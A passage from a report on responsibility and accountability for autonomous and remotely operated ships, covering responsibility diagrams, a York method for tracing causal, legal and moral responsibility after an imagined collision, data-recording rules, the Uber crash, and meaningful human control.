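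| Do they have the information they need? | Somebody would have to guess | Fail: the supervisor does not know whether the ship will continue or go to a waiting area |
| Do they have enough time? | The diagram has names but no times | Fail: the warning takes 11 of the 15 minutes available |
| Who steps in if someone is busy? | There is no second name | Fail: only one supervisor works at night |
| Who decides when the emergency is over? | The plan ends when the ship reaches safe water | Fail: nobody has the authority to resume the voyage |
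| Do contracts and rosters match the diagram? | A duty appears only in the diagram | Fail: the provider has no contractual duty to tell the centre how long repairs will take |
| Could those who must answer have affected the result? | Somebody answers for an event they could not influence | Unclear: the master is responsible but cannot reach the ship |
| What evidence will remain? | The only log is ashore | Pass: the ship stores its own log |

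The 15 minutes is how long the ship takes to cover three miles at 12 knots. Suppose the supervisor needs two minutes to confirm the failure and four to make the call, and the coastguard needs another five to broadcast a warning. The ship is then four minutes, or 0.8 miles, away when the fishing crew hear the warning. The navigation system should avoid the boat anyway, but if it has not detected the boat, four minutes may be too short for a crew with nets in the water.

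The designers therefore have the navigation system give the first warning by broadcasting a recorded message over the ship's own radio as soon as the connection fails. The supplier must make sure this works, and the owner must arrange regular tests. The supervisor still telephones the coastguard, using a line from a different provider. Under the voyage plan, the ship now goes to a named waiting area after five minutes without a connection, so the supervisor can tell the coastguard where it is heading. The designers also put a second supervisor on call at night, give the master the authority to resume the voyage, and ask the owner to add the missing duty to the provider's contract.

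The master remains responsible while out of contact with the ship, so the designers also record what the master could do beforehand, such as approving the waiting area or refusing to let the ship sail without a working radio.

The reviewer should then ask the centre to disconnect the ship in a drill, preferably at night. Even if the revised plan passes every item on the list, it could still fail because the coastguard's telephone number is out of date.

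### Evidence that the diagrams improve designs

None of the studies described so far compared designs produced with and without a responsibility diagram. The evidence that the diagrams improve designs is therefore weak, though there is somewhat better evidence that asking who does what reveals omissions.

Hoem's workshop is the closest maritime example. Participants found problems that an earlier hazard analysis of the ferry had missed, as well as several it had identified. But they used a chart of events, not a responsibility diagram, and nobody measured whether operators performed better with a revised control centre. Ryan and colleagues used responsibility diagrams in their work on the diabetes tool and found missing tasks, but nobody tested whether the changes made the tool safer.

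Mørkrid, Fjørtoft and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Resilience in a Maritime Autonomous Transport System*, studied a case closer to the invented ship, in which one remote operator was responsible for three small container ships. They drew diagrams of who takes part in each activity and added possible threats and safeguards. One danger they named was that operators might be unable to handle every critical situation. However, the causes and safeguards they worked through concerned matters such as language problems and missing cargo documents, and they did not examine whether one person could cope with three ships. They only meant the example to illustrate the method, but it shows that a team can include the right people in a diagram and still not examine the most obvious question about them.

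A better test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write a concept of operations for a ship and hide 20 faults in it, such as a duty without an owner or a stand-in who is already busy. Half of the review teams would draw a responsibility diagram, and the other half would spend the same time checking the text against an ordinary checklist. The researchers would count the faults each team found and the false problems it reported. The results would show whether drawing the diagram is worth the effort, though not whether it makes ships safer.

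For now, designers have good reason to draw the diagrams, because drawing them costs much less than rebuilding a control room. A flag state has less reason to give credit for them, and it should not accept fewer operators or a shorter safety margin just because the applicant has submitted a clear diagram.

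## Tracing responsibility after a collision

The responsibility diagram that designers draw for approval shows what each actor is supposed to do. After a collision, an investigator has to find out what each actor did and which failures justify a claim, a prosecution or blame. Porter and colleagues at the University of York offer a method for this, published in its final version in 2025, and demonstrate it on an imaginary collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed one.

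### Actors, senses and occurrences

The method takes apart the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor is an AI-based system, an individual or an institution. "Responsible" has a causal, role, legal or moral sense. The occurrence is one of seven things, six of which fit in a table:

| | By software (marked with an asterisk) | By a person or institution |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Classifying a distant boat as a wave | Approving the software for use |
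| Action | Turning to starboard | Telephoning the coastguard |
| Omission | Producing no classification at all | Leaving a camera dirty |

The seventh is a consequence, such as a collision or an injury. It may follow from any of the other six, or from a physical event such as a storm.

The asterisk distinguishes a "decision" made by machine-learning software from a manager's decision, because nobody has completely specified how the software should reach its outputs. It is also a warning to the investigator not to stop at the software. If a failed classification led to the collision, somebody trained, tested and installed the classifier, and somebody decided that it was good enough.

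Software has only tasks in this framework, partly because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers deny it moral duties because it lacks consciousness or understanding, but relying on choice is easier for an investigator because it requires no theory of consciousness. Companies can have legal and moral duities as well as tasks, since the law treats them as persons and their members can choose. If nobody yet knows which employee made a decision, the investigator can start the arrow at the company for the time being.

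The framework does not allow every combination. For instance, it attaches liability only to consequences, on the grounds that somebody must first have suffered harm. That suits claims for compensation but is too narrow for criminal law, because the owner of a dangerously unsafe ship can commit an offence while it is still in port.

### The conditions for each sense

An investigator may draw an arrow only if the actor meets the conditions for that sense of responsibility:

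| Sense | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Causal | The actor or event was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result |
| Legal: negligence | The actor owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it; the breach caused the harm; the harm was within the scope of the duty |
| Legal: crime | The actor did what the offence prohibits, and did so with the required intention, knowledge or recklessness |
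| Moral: attributability | The actor was a cause, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result |
| Moral: accountability | The actor meets the conditions for attributability and also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally expect |

Role responsibility has no such conditions. It has only the criteria for a well-assigned duty, which the designers of the invented ship applied to its lookout.

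The causal condition is known as the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Dirty cameras alone are not enough to cause a collision, but they are enough when combined with a lost connection, another ship on a collision course and software that copes badly with poor images. Those other conditions would not have been enough without the dirty cameras, so the dirty cameras are a cause.

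Under a simpler test, a factor is a cause only if the collision would not have happened without it. Suppose the classifier also had a fault that stopped it recognising ships from one particular angle, even in perfect pictures. Cleaning the cameras alone would not have prevented the collision, and neither would correcting the fault alone, so neither problem counts as a cause under the simpler test. Under NESS, both are causes, because each completes a set of conditions that is sufficient for the collision and does not include the other.

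NESS can give the wrong result when two failures share a cause. A storm might break the connection and also coat the lenses with salt, and an investigator who found both failures could wrongly conclude that one caused the other. Porter and colleagues accept that such cases probably need a more sophisticated test, such as asking whether the second failure would still have happened without the first.

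The two moral senses of responsibility are easy to confuse. Attributability means that the event was the actor's doing and the actor can fairly be asked for reasons. Accountability means that the actor deserves blame. If a master deliberately runs a ship aground to avoid a crowded ferry, the grounding is attributable to the master, who should explain it but probably deserves thanks rather than blame.

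In the framework, some senses of responsibility depend on others. An actor can be liable for a result, or be its author, only if the actor was a cause of it. Liability also requires a legal duty, and moral accountability requires a moral duty or a general standard of care.

Neither contributing to a collision nor having a relevant duty is enough by itself to make someone liable. A communications provider whose satellite fails without warning is a cause of the lost connection, but it may have breached no duty. An owner who had a duty to keep the cameras clean, and did so, is not liable just because the duty existed. In an earlier version of their paper, Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation that responsibility for decisions based on AI should "always" be attributable to people according to their role. They object that harm can still follow when people do their jobs properly.

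The distinction between causing harm and being at fault for it also matters to safety investigators. NHS England advises those who investigate harm to patients to avoid the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated once everybody understands the distinction. They are right that the two are different, but this may not be very reassuring to a remote operator who might face prosecution.

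The claim that liability requires a cause and a duty has exceptions. Ryan and colleagues point out that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence. Claims under product liability statutes can also succeed without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The two requirements fit negligence well, but an investigator should check other kinds of liability separately.

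### The imaginary collision

In the scenario, a remote operator is controlling the crewless ship on its way between two ports. The operator sees that the ship will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course. Before the operator can send a command, the connection fails. The crewless ship detects the failure and switches to autonomous operation.

An automated ship's collision-avoidance system combines information from cameras, radar, echo sounders and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It is raining heavily, and salt covers the camera lenses because of poor maintenance. The system was trained on some poor images, but none as bad as these, which may show the other ship at an unusual angle or half hidden by a wave. The system does not classify the other ship in time, so it does not calculate how to avoid it.

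The other crew expect the ship to follow the collision regulations, and their tracking system does not show what the ship will do next. By the time they realise it will not turn, they are too close to get out of the way. Several of them die, and a large amount of fuel spills into the sea.

### Events and causes

Porter and colleagues first choose the consequence to explain. They take the deaths and leave out the pollution. They then trace back to the occurrences that led to the collision, and from those to the actors behind them:

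| Occurrence | Kind | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails | Omission | Communications provider |
| The ship receives no command to turn | Omission | Remote operator |
| The cameras are in poor condition | Omission | Owner, and possibly the manufacturers of the ship and the sensors |
| The collision-avoidance system goes into use as safe | Decision | Ship manufacturer |
| The other ship remains unclassified | Omission by software | Collision-avoidance system |
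| The system does not start an avoiding turn | Omission by software | Collision-avoidance system |

The occurrences form two paths, one through the operator and the other through the software, and both had to fail for the collision to happen. The operator would have changed course if the connection had held, and the software might have done so if the cameras had been clean.

Every link in this first layer is causal and has equal weight. The manufacturer's decision, possibly made several years earlier, is as much a cause as the missing turn. The operator also appears in the diagram because the absence of a command was a necessary element of the set.

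The diagram does not include the rain. In the earlier version, Porter and colleagues explain that they chose to leave out the weather as a matter of judgement. This makes sense if the aim is to find who should answer for the collision. But a designer trying to prevent another collision would want the rain included, because clean lenses might not have been enough in such a downpour.

### Roles

The second layer adds what each actor was supposed to do. Porter and colleagues assume, for the example, that the provider, the operator, the owner, the software supplier and the manufacturers of the ship and the sensors all had legal duties to prevent the occurrences that led to the collision. A new box shows the operator's duty to change course under the collision regulations, and a new link shows the contractual duties of companies further up the software supply chain.

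The software's links now represent only tasks. The link from the failed connection to the missing command is still purely causal, because a failed connection has no duties.

To save space, Porter and colleagues replace the causal label with a role label wherever an actor has both. An investigator should not copy this, because once the label on the owner's arrow changes, a reader cannot tell whether the owner's neglect contributed to the collision or whether looking after the cameras was simply the owner's job. Porter and colleagues suggest separate coloured lines for a larger drawing, which would solve the problem.

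### Liability

To determine liability, the investigator has to ask whether each actor breached its duty and whether the breach caused the deaths. The questions about breach are whether the owner had the cameras inspected, whether the ship's manufacturer installed them correctly and explained how to maintain them, whether the sensor manufacturer allowed for salt water, and whether the communications service was of satisfactory quality.

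Several links can be ruled out at this point. The software cannot be liable. The provider may have broken its contract with the owner, but it normally owes contractual duties only to the owner, so the families of the dead would have to show that it also owed the seafarers a duty of care. The operator had a duty to turn the ship, but can hardly have breached it by failing to send a command over a dead connection.

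Porter and colleagues assume that a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer has succeeded, so the only remaining solid line of liability runs from the manufacturer to the deaths. Dashed lines show other possible claims and prosecutions. An actor could be prosecuted for offences under the shipping statutes, or for manslaughter if it grossly breached its duty of care.

They also expect claimants to be tempted to sue whoever designed, made or maintained the cameras, because a dirty lens is much easier to prove than the software's omissions, which could be extremely complicated to trace to a particular person or company. A lawyer for the families may need only one successful claim, so the liability layer may show who was easiest to sue rather than every fault a safety investigator would want to find. An owner should therefore not use it to decide what to repair.

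### Moral responsibility and the missing alarm

The last layer starts with the operator's failure to send a command. The operator was a cause of the collision in the NESS sense and knew it was about to happen, but could not reach the ship. The control condition therefore fails, which removes the operator's moral link to the missing command.

The owner has a weaker defence. It could presumably have had the cameras cleaned, and it would probably have foreseen that neglecting them made a collision more likely when the ship was steering itself. The ship's manufacturer could have refused to approve the collision-avoidance system, unless somebody there was acting under duress. It is harder to say what the manufacturer could have foreseen. Its engineers must have known that no classifier recognises everything, but they may not have known that this one was weak enough to cause a fatal collision.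 Their test results would be very important evidence of what they knew.

Porter and colleagues then add the box for raising an alarm, and the operator has to meet the moral conditions all over again:

- **Cause:** a warning would have to have reached the other crew early enough for them to turn or slow down. If not, its absence made no difference.
- **Control:** the operator needed a radio or telephone that did not depend on the lost connection.
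- **Knowledge:** the operator had already seen that the ships would collide, so this condition is easy to meet.
- **Duty:** warning people in danger is a moral duty, or at least something that most people would expect of anyone in the operator's seat.

The scenario does not establish whether the operator could have raised the alarm, or whether not doing so breached a moral duty. Porter and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that both are true, and they draw the link as a dashed line.

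A general standard of care is enough to meet the fourth condition, so the operator might be morally accountable for not raising the alarm even if nobody had assigned that duty. Nobody had at first on the invented ship. A negligence claim would be harder to make because the families would have to establish a legal duty. An operator with no instructions about warnings could escape liability but still deserve some blame, so designers who leave the duty out of the responsibility diagram protect the operator less than it might seem.

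The moral links in the diagram show that several actors plausibly share responsibility for the deaths. Porter and colleagues suggest that those who had more control might carry more of it, but they do not work out how much.

### Testing the method

The collision is imaginary, so Porter and colleagues could decide that the owner had neglected the cameras. In a real investigation, the ship might have sunk, and the owner might insist that the lenses were clean while the supplier disputes it. The example is useful for showing how to organise findings, but it doesn't show how to reach them.

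They also admit to leaving variables out of the causal diagram for clarity. Such omissions can affect which mistakes a diagram is able to show. An earlier version of the paper, by largely the same people, included local and international regulators among the actors behind the collision. The published version leaves out regulators, legislators and certification bodies to keep the diagrams small. If a regulator had approved the ship without asking who would clean its cameras, only the earlier diagram would have a place for that mistake.

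They reply that responsibility in real cases may be very complicated, but one has to start somewhere or give up on the question. Users can then examine any part of the diagram more closely, and the conditions help them say exactly what is unclear, such as whether a harm was within the scope of a duty. This is a fair defence of a method for structuring discussion. An official investigation needs more, and its diagram should at least come with a list of the actors left out and the reasons for omitting them.

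Two omissions would probably trouble an investigator more than the missing regulators. First, the list of actors with legal duties leaves out the other ship's crew, although the collision regulations require their ship to keep a proper lookout too. Second, nobody asks why the crewless ship did not slow down. Radar does not need clean lenses, so the system may well have detected an object ahead without identifying it. Somebody decided how the system should treat unidentified objects, and the diagram should show that decision in a separate box.

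Another limit is that the diagram gives every cause equal weight. Porter and colleagues reply that it can support a discussion of weight, and that philosophers have already proposed several measures, such as the proportion of the outcome a cause accounts for, but they do not choose one. When two ships are at fault, British courts divide liability for damage to the ships in proportion to each one's fault, so somebody eventually has to weigh the failures. Until then, a dozen identical arrows could give the impression that everyone was only slightly responsible.

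### Real accidents

The best evidence that the approach works on real events is an analysis of the Uber crash in Arizona. For each of eight findings, Ryan and colleagues recorded the related duties, whether the finding contributed to the death and whether anyone was liable. Seven contributed, including four failings by the company, but only the one about the safety driver led to a conviction. A table like this may be more useful than the diagram because readers can quickly see where causation and legal liability differ.

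Ryan and colleagues hold the company morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its inadequate risk analysis. They think the inadequate analysis was possibly not voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver, partly out of fear for the organisation's survival. That might excuse an engineer whose manager discouraged questions, but it is a much weaker excuse for the company, which could have slowed the project down. If commercial pressure counts as a lack of control, the owner in the ship scenario could also escape moral responsibility by showing that cleaning the cameras was expensive.

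Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective and plan to develop criteria for them. They also want to model causal contributions in more depth, including the severity and likelihood of their effects. The later application that Porter and colleagues cite, from 2025, deals with the risk of bias in a machine-learning model, so it does not test the method on another accident.

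The collision between the crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* and the uncrewed vessel *X-18* on 19 September 2025 is a suitable case for tracing responsibility. It happened at a North Sea wind farm about 30 miles from Lowestoft, and Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) opened an investigation. According to Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision*, *X-18* was a survey-class vessel and *Iceni Legend* could carry 12 passengers and three crew.

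*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes a similar accident without naming the vessels. The crew transfer vessel was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection and did not see the uncrewed vessel, which was low in the water and sank immediately. An investigator could start a diagram with the glare, the crew's failure to see the vessel, and the design decision that made it so low. Important boxes about the uncrewed vessel would be empty, such as whether it detected the other vessel and whether anyone ashore was watching. This collision reverses the York scenario because the human lookout failed.

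In Britain, no single body would complete the diagram. Under a memorandum of understanding between the Crown Prosecution Service and the accident investigation branches, investigators have to work without apportioning blame or liability, while prosecutors deal with offences. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch could therefore draw the events, the causes and probably the roles. Prosecutors and courts would deal with liability. No official body is responsible for the moral layer, so the companies involved would have to draw it themselves, despite their obvious interest in what it shows.

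### The records an investigator needs

On 24 October 2023, two crewed ships, the cargo ship *Verity* and the bulk carrier *Polesie*, collided in the German Bight. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) reports that *Verity* sank and five people died. *Verity* had no voyage data recorder, because the rules did not require one, and its officer of the watch was among the dead. Investigators therefore could not fully reconstruct the final decisions on its bridge, according to gCaptain's *Fatal German Bight Ship Collision Was Wholly Avoidable, MAIB Says*.

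One advantage of a crewless ship is that its operator is ashore and survives a collision to answer questions. But the operator cannot explain what the ship did after the connection failed, so investigators need the ship's own records for that.

Under IMO's MASS Code, every autonomous ship should meet the existing requirements for voyage data recorders. Its systems should also log enough data to restore a complete record of the ship's operation, including any remote operations and automated decisions. Owners should keep the data for at least 30 days, give it to investigators on request and, after an incident, be able to protect and retrieve what is stored on board.

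Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2023) is more specific. It lists what to record on the vessel and at the control centre, including which centre has control, any handover, the pictures operators see, and every rudder and propulsion order along with the response. It is voluntary, and a new version has since appeared, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024). The 2023 list covers some links in the York diagram much better than others:

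| Link | Records that would establish it | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider to failed connection | Signals sent and received at both ends; the provider's network log | Signals only |
| Operator to missing command | Orders entered ashore; orders the ship received; the operator's screen | Yes |
| Owner to dirty cameras | Cleaning checklists; maintenance budget; the manufacturer's instructions | No |
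| Dirty cameras to failed classification | Original images; the classifier's outputs and how certain it was; the software version | Only images shown to operators |
| Failed classification to missing turn | Manoeuvres the system considered; rudder and engine orders | Orders only |
| Manufacturer to approval of the system | Test reports; known weaknesses; the name of whoever approved it | No |
| Operator to missing alarm | Control-room audio and video; radio recordings; written procedures | All but the procedures |
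| Other crew to late reaction | The other ship's voyage data recorder | No |

The gaps are mostly in the software and the companies' own decisions. Neil Salter of IMarEST says in Ocean Oculus' *Autonomous vessel accountability* that investigators always ask what information people had and what they did with it. They will ask the same about the algorithms, and Salter is sure that the law will require ships to record how the algorithms processed information. The MASS Code already moves toward such a requirement, but it does not specify which of a classifier's outputs the ship should keep.

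If the ship has kept the original images and the exact software version, an investigator can digitally remove the salt from the images and run the classifier again. If it then recognises the other ship, the link from the dirty cameras is much stronger. If it still fails, the investigator should look harder at the supplier. An update installed the day after the collision could make this test impossible unless somebody has saved the old version.

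Accurate clocks matter almost as much. If the operator pressed the button at 14:03:10 and the connection failed at 14:03:12, the command may have reached the ship, and the investigator has to ask why the ship did not respond. But if the centre's clock was five seconds slow, the operator actually pressed the button at 14:03:15, after the connection had failed. Maritime UK recommends taking the time from an external source both on the vessel and ashore, which should prevent such disputes.

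Maritime UK suggests that owners keep data stored inside the vessel for at least 30 days, but only 48 hours for the fixed and float-free recorders. That is long enough to cover the final hours before a collision, provided that somebody recovers the recorder. But an engineer may have approved the collision-avoidance system five years earlier and since left the company. Manufacturers and suppliers should therefore keep test reports and approvals for as long as any ship uses the software.

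## Whether the operator named in the diagram can fairly be held to account

An accountability diagram can always end at a named person, whether or not that person is morally responsible. Suppose the navigation system of the invented ship alerts the remote operator 20 seconds before the ship hits a yacht, while the operator is dealing with a fire on another ship. An investigator can draw an arrow from the operator to "did not take over" and label it "accountable". The operator had that duty and did not carry it out. But nobody could have taken over in 20 seconds in those circumstances, so the operator does not meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

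### Blame and legal claims that stop at the operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who have limited control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines still blamed human error.

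Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has not malfunctioned, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. The same problem could arise with ships. If a flag state approves a navigation system because it gives four minutes' warning, the system will have met its specification whenever a collision follows such a warning, even if the operator received three warnings at once.

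Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident. This is plausible, but Elish chose the accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame.

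A "liability sink" is the legal counterpart. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare it to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Their example is a doctor who must accept or reject an AI system's recommendation without knowing how the system reached it. If the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer has two reasons to pursue the doctor. Negligence is usually easier to prove than a defect in opaque software, and the doctor's employer has to pay for the doctor's negligence, so there will be money to collect. But the employer is liable on this basis only if the doctor is found to be at fault.

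Remote operators may have less to fear from compensation claims, because the shipowner is an obvious defendant and has insurance. But an operator sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally, whatever insurance or employer they had.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

Porter and colleagues give the 2018 Uber crash as a real example of a liability sink. The official records support them only in part. The US accident investigator reconstructed the last few seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

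| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but its design rules out emergency braking just to soften an impact | Still looking down |
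| About 1 | Relies on the driver to act | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Relies on the driver to act | Starts to steer left |

The phone was streaming a television show. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named the driver's distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars and switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking. It could check whether its operators were paying attention, but rarely did. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had therefore created a job in which this failure was predictable, and had removed most of the protection against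 it.

The legal outcome was more lopsided. Within days of the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, as Elish recounts. Because the local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber, another county's attorney, Polk, reviewed the case (Polk, 2019). She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

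Vasquez was originally charged with negligent homicide, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian* (2023) confirms, but never stood trial on that charge. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records a guilty plea to endangerment and three years of supervised probation. The offence is "undesignated", so the court can later class it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Uber had already settled with the victim's family.

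The driver therefore bore all of the criminal liability but not the civil claim. The question raised in the Arizona State Law Journal, whether anyone can reasonably respond instantly in such a situation, suits a driver who must suddenly take over from the car. But Vasquez had to watch the road throughout the trip, and doing so would have given her more than five seconds to respond. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent. The unfairness is that the courts never linked the company to the missing second operator, the disabled brakes and the unchecked drivers. A fair diagram would keep the driver's line and add lines from the company to each of these failures.

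The remote operator of the invented ship would have a much better defence than Vasquez. Someone who supervises three ships has to rely on the alerts, so an operator who misses a yacht because no alert came has not neglected the job in the same way.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

The opposite problem is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a responsibility gap could arise. People value autonomous systems because they can deal with situations nobody planned for, but that ability means they will sometimes behave in ways nobody could fully predict. It is unfair to blame people for behaviour they did not sufficiently control. So when such a system injures someone, it may seem right to blame somebody even though no individual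 deserves it.

Given the NTSB's findings, the Uber crash is a poor example of a case in which neither the driver nor the designer had enough control, though it is often cited as one. The driver could have watched the road, and the company could have left automatic emergency braking on.

A better example is a yacht covered in festival lights, which the hypothetical ship's classifier wrongly labels as part of the town behind it. Suppose the ship hits the yacht even though nobody was careless. The supplier had tested the software properly, the owner had provided enough operators, and nothing on the screen looked odd.

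Even here, the responsibility gap is smaller than it looks. The owner chose an acceptable error rate, perhaps one missed boat in 200, and the flag state approved it. That decision is attributable to them, and they can fairly be asked to defend it, even if they deserve no blame for this particular miss. Porter and colleagues go further, arguing that moral responsibility for what AI systems do must trace back to people and institutions unless responsibility can disappear. That claim is too strong for a case like this one. An investigator should leave the blame line out of the diagram and make sure that someone pays compensation.

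### Control that means something

The usual reply to the responsibility gap is "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. On this view, a person who stays close enough to the system's decisions can be responsible for the results. Its defenders describe the conditions differently. Albrecht and colleagues require the operator to have a significant part in the decision and enough expertise to judge it. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, require enough knowledge to understand the system and the power to intervene. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren lists authority, situational awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene, and contrasts these with "a symbolic emergency button".

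These lists overlap enough to make a practical test. If the operator lacked one of the conditions, the investigator should ask who was supposed to provide it:

| What the operator needs | Who to ask if it was missing |
|---|---|
| Authority to overrule the system | The owner, who wrote the division of tasks into the concept of operations |
| A clear picture of the situation | The supplier of the display and alerts |
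| Expertise | The owner, who arranges the training |
| Enough time | The owner, who decides how many ships each operator has, or the supplier if the alert came late |
| Working controls | The shipbuilder or the communications provider |

Other definitions cover more than the operator. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that a system should respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its behaviour should be traceable to at least one person in its design or use who understands it. That person could be an engineer. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, define control as something that people, technology and organisation provide together, within human limits, to avoid accidents. A ship that almost never has accidents could meet this definition and still leave a gap in responsibility,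 with nobody to blame when an accident does happen.

Johnsen and Park drew on published research, interviews with experts and case studies to work out what control requires in practice. During design, they want engineers to analyse the critical tasks, limit the number of alarms and test the system with its users. Once the system is in service, the company should minimise safety-critical work at night, when alertness drops, and check how people really do the job. Norwegian law also gives companies a "see-to" duty to actively check that their contractors work safely. In a responsibility diagram, an arrow from the owner to the contractor's work would show this duty, which the owner could not shed by outsourcing the control centre.

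Johnsen and Park oppose blaming operators, especially those who had poor systems or training, or less than 3 to 10 minutes to understand a new situation. The ten-minute figure comes from an alarm guideline that allows six high-priority alarms an hour. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and Park regard as an exceptional minimum.

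This is a useful starting point, but six alarms an hour limits workload and doesn't measure how long people take to understand a problem. A time limit would also protect an operator whom the system calls without warning, but it would excuse Vasquez, who had less than six seconds but was supposed to be watching already.

European aviation rules better distinguish honest mistakes from gross negligence. Their principle of "just culture" protects front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence. An operator who reached the third of three alarms too late would probably be protected, while one who was watching television might be punished.

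Johnsen and Park want accident investigators to treat human error as the start of the inquiry and to look for design problems behind it. They reject the common claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents, because it has no scientific basis. But they also report a discussion that started from the premise that poor design causes 80% of all accidents, while the studies they cite put the figure at 40–50%. Investigators should not assume that either human error or poor design caused an accident.

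Saghafian and colleagues, including Johnsen and Park, reviewed 12 articles that mention human oversight. They observe that the operator ends up responsible for the consequences despite playing a smaller part and understanding less of what the system does. The review is narrow because it covers only articles from a 2022 search that use the word "oversight". They end with the good question of whether every system needs to be highly autonomous.

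### How far control can reach at sea

Albrecht and colleagues think that some systems are too autonomous for meaningful human control. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Operators can be responsible for a system's decisions only if they take a significant part in them and have the expertise to judge them.
2. Asking an operator to approve every decision does not guarantee this. An operator who is unqualified or in a hurry may approve everything, like someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Even experts tend to trust a machine over their own judgement.
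3. Distance makes it harder to take part. Bandwidth at sea is low, radio barely works under water, and sound signals arrive late. An operator ashore also cannot feel the ship's motion or an odd vibration.
4. If the operator examines each decision properly, the system loses the speed and independence that made it worth using. If the operator keeps up with the system instead, the control exists in name only.
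5. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy, and with any use in which removing people is itself the advantage.

They conclude that where responsibility is essential, as with weapons, designers should choose systems that advise people or take over only the less sensitive tasks. In other cases, highly autonomous systems may be acceptable if their safety is clear.

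The fourth step carries most of the weight, and it depends on how fast decisions have to be. A weapon that shoots down missiles has no time to wait for a person. The invented ship often does. If it recognises another vessel ten minutes before it must turn, an operator can examine the proposed turn for two minutes without delaying anything. The argument therefore reaches some maritime systems and not others:

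| System | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|
| Software that advises an officer on the bridge | No, because the officer makes the decision from the start |
| Ship under remote control, with a reliable connection | No, although the operator knows less than someone aboard would |
| Invented ship on the open coast, with ten minutes' warning | Only to small swerves that nobody reviews |
| The same ship when all three ships raise alerts at once | Yes, if the operator reaches it too late |
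| Any ship that has lost its connection to shore | Yes, until the connection returns |
| Underwater vehicle on a long mission | Yes, for nearly all of its decisions |
| Ship designed to sail without any human supervision | Yes |

A ship can move from one row to another within minutes. A designer who accepts the argument can still design autonomous ships, but cannot describe the operator as in control for the whole voyage.

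Albrecht and colleagues also claim that meaningful human control is the only answer so far to the responsibility gap. This is true at most of the moral gap. Holding manufacturers responsible for their software closes the legal gap without anyone controlling each decision. They also rule out arrangements in which people decide only when and how to use a system, because nobody then controls what it does afterwards. But a master who sends the ship out in fog can still be held to account for that decision. Most accidents involve such a decision, and it is often a better place to draw the accountability line than the last 20 seconds.

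### Changing who answers for the yacht

In the opening example, the operator had a duty to take over and 20 seconds to do it. The owner could give the operator more support, the law could make the supplier or the owner pay, or the flag state could restrict where the ship steers itself. Each would change different links:

| Remedy | Links that change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
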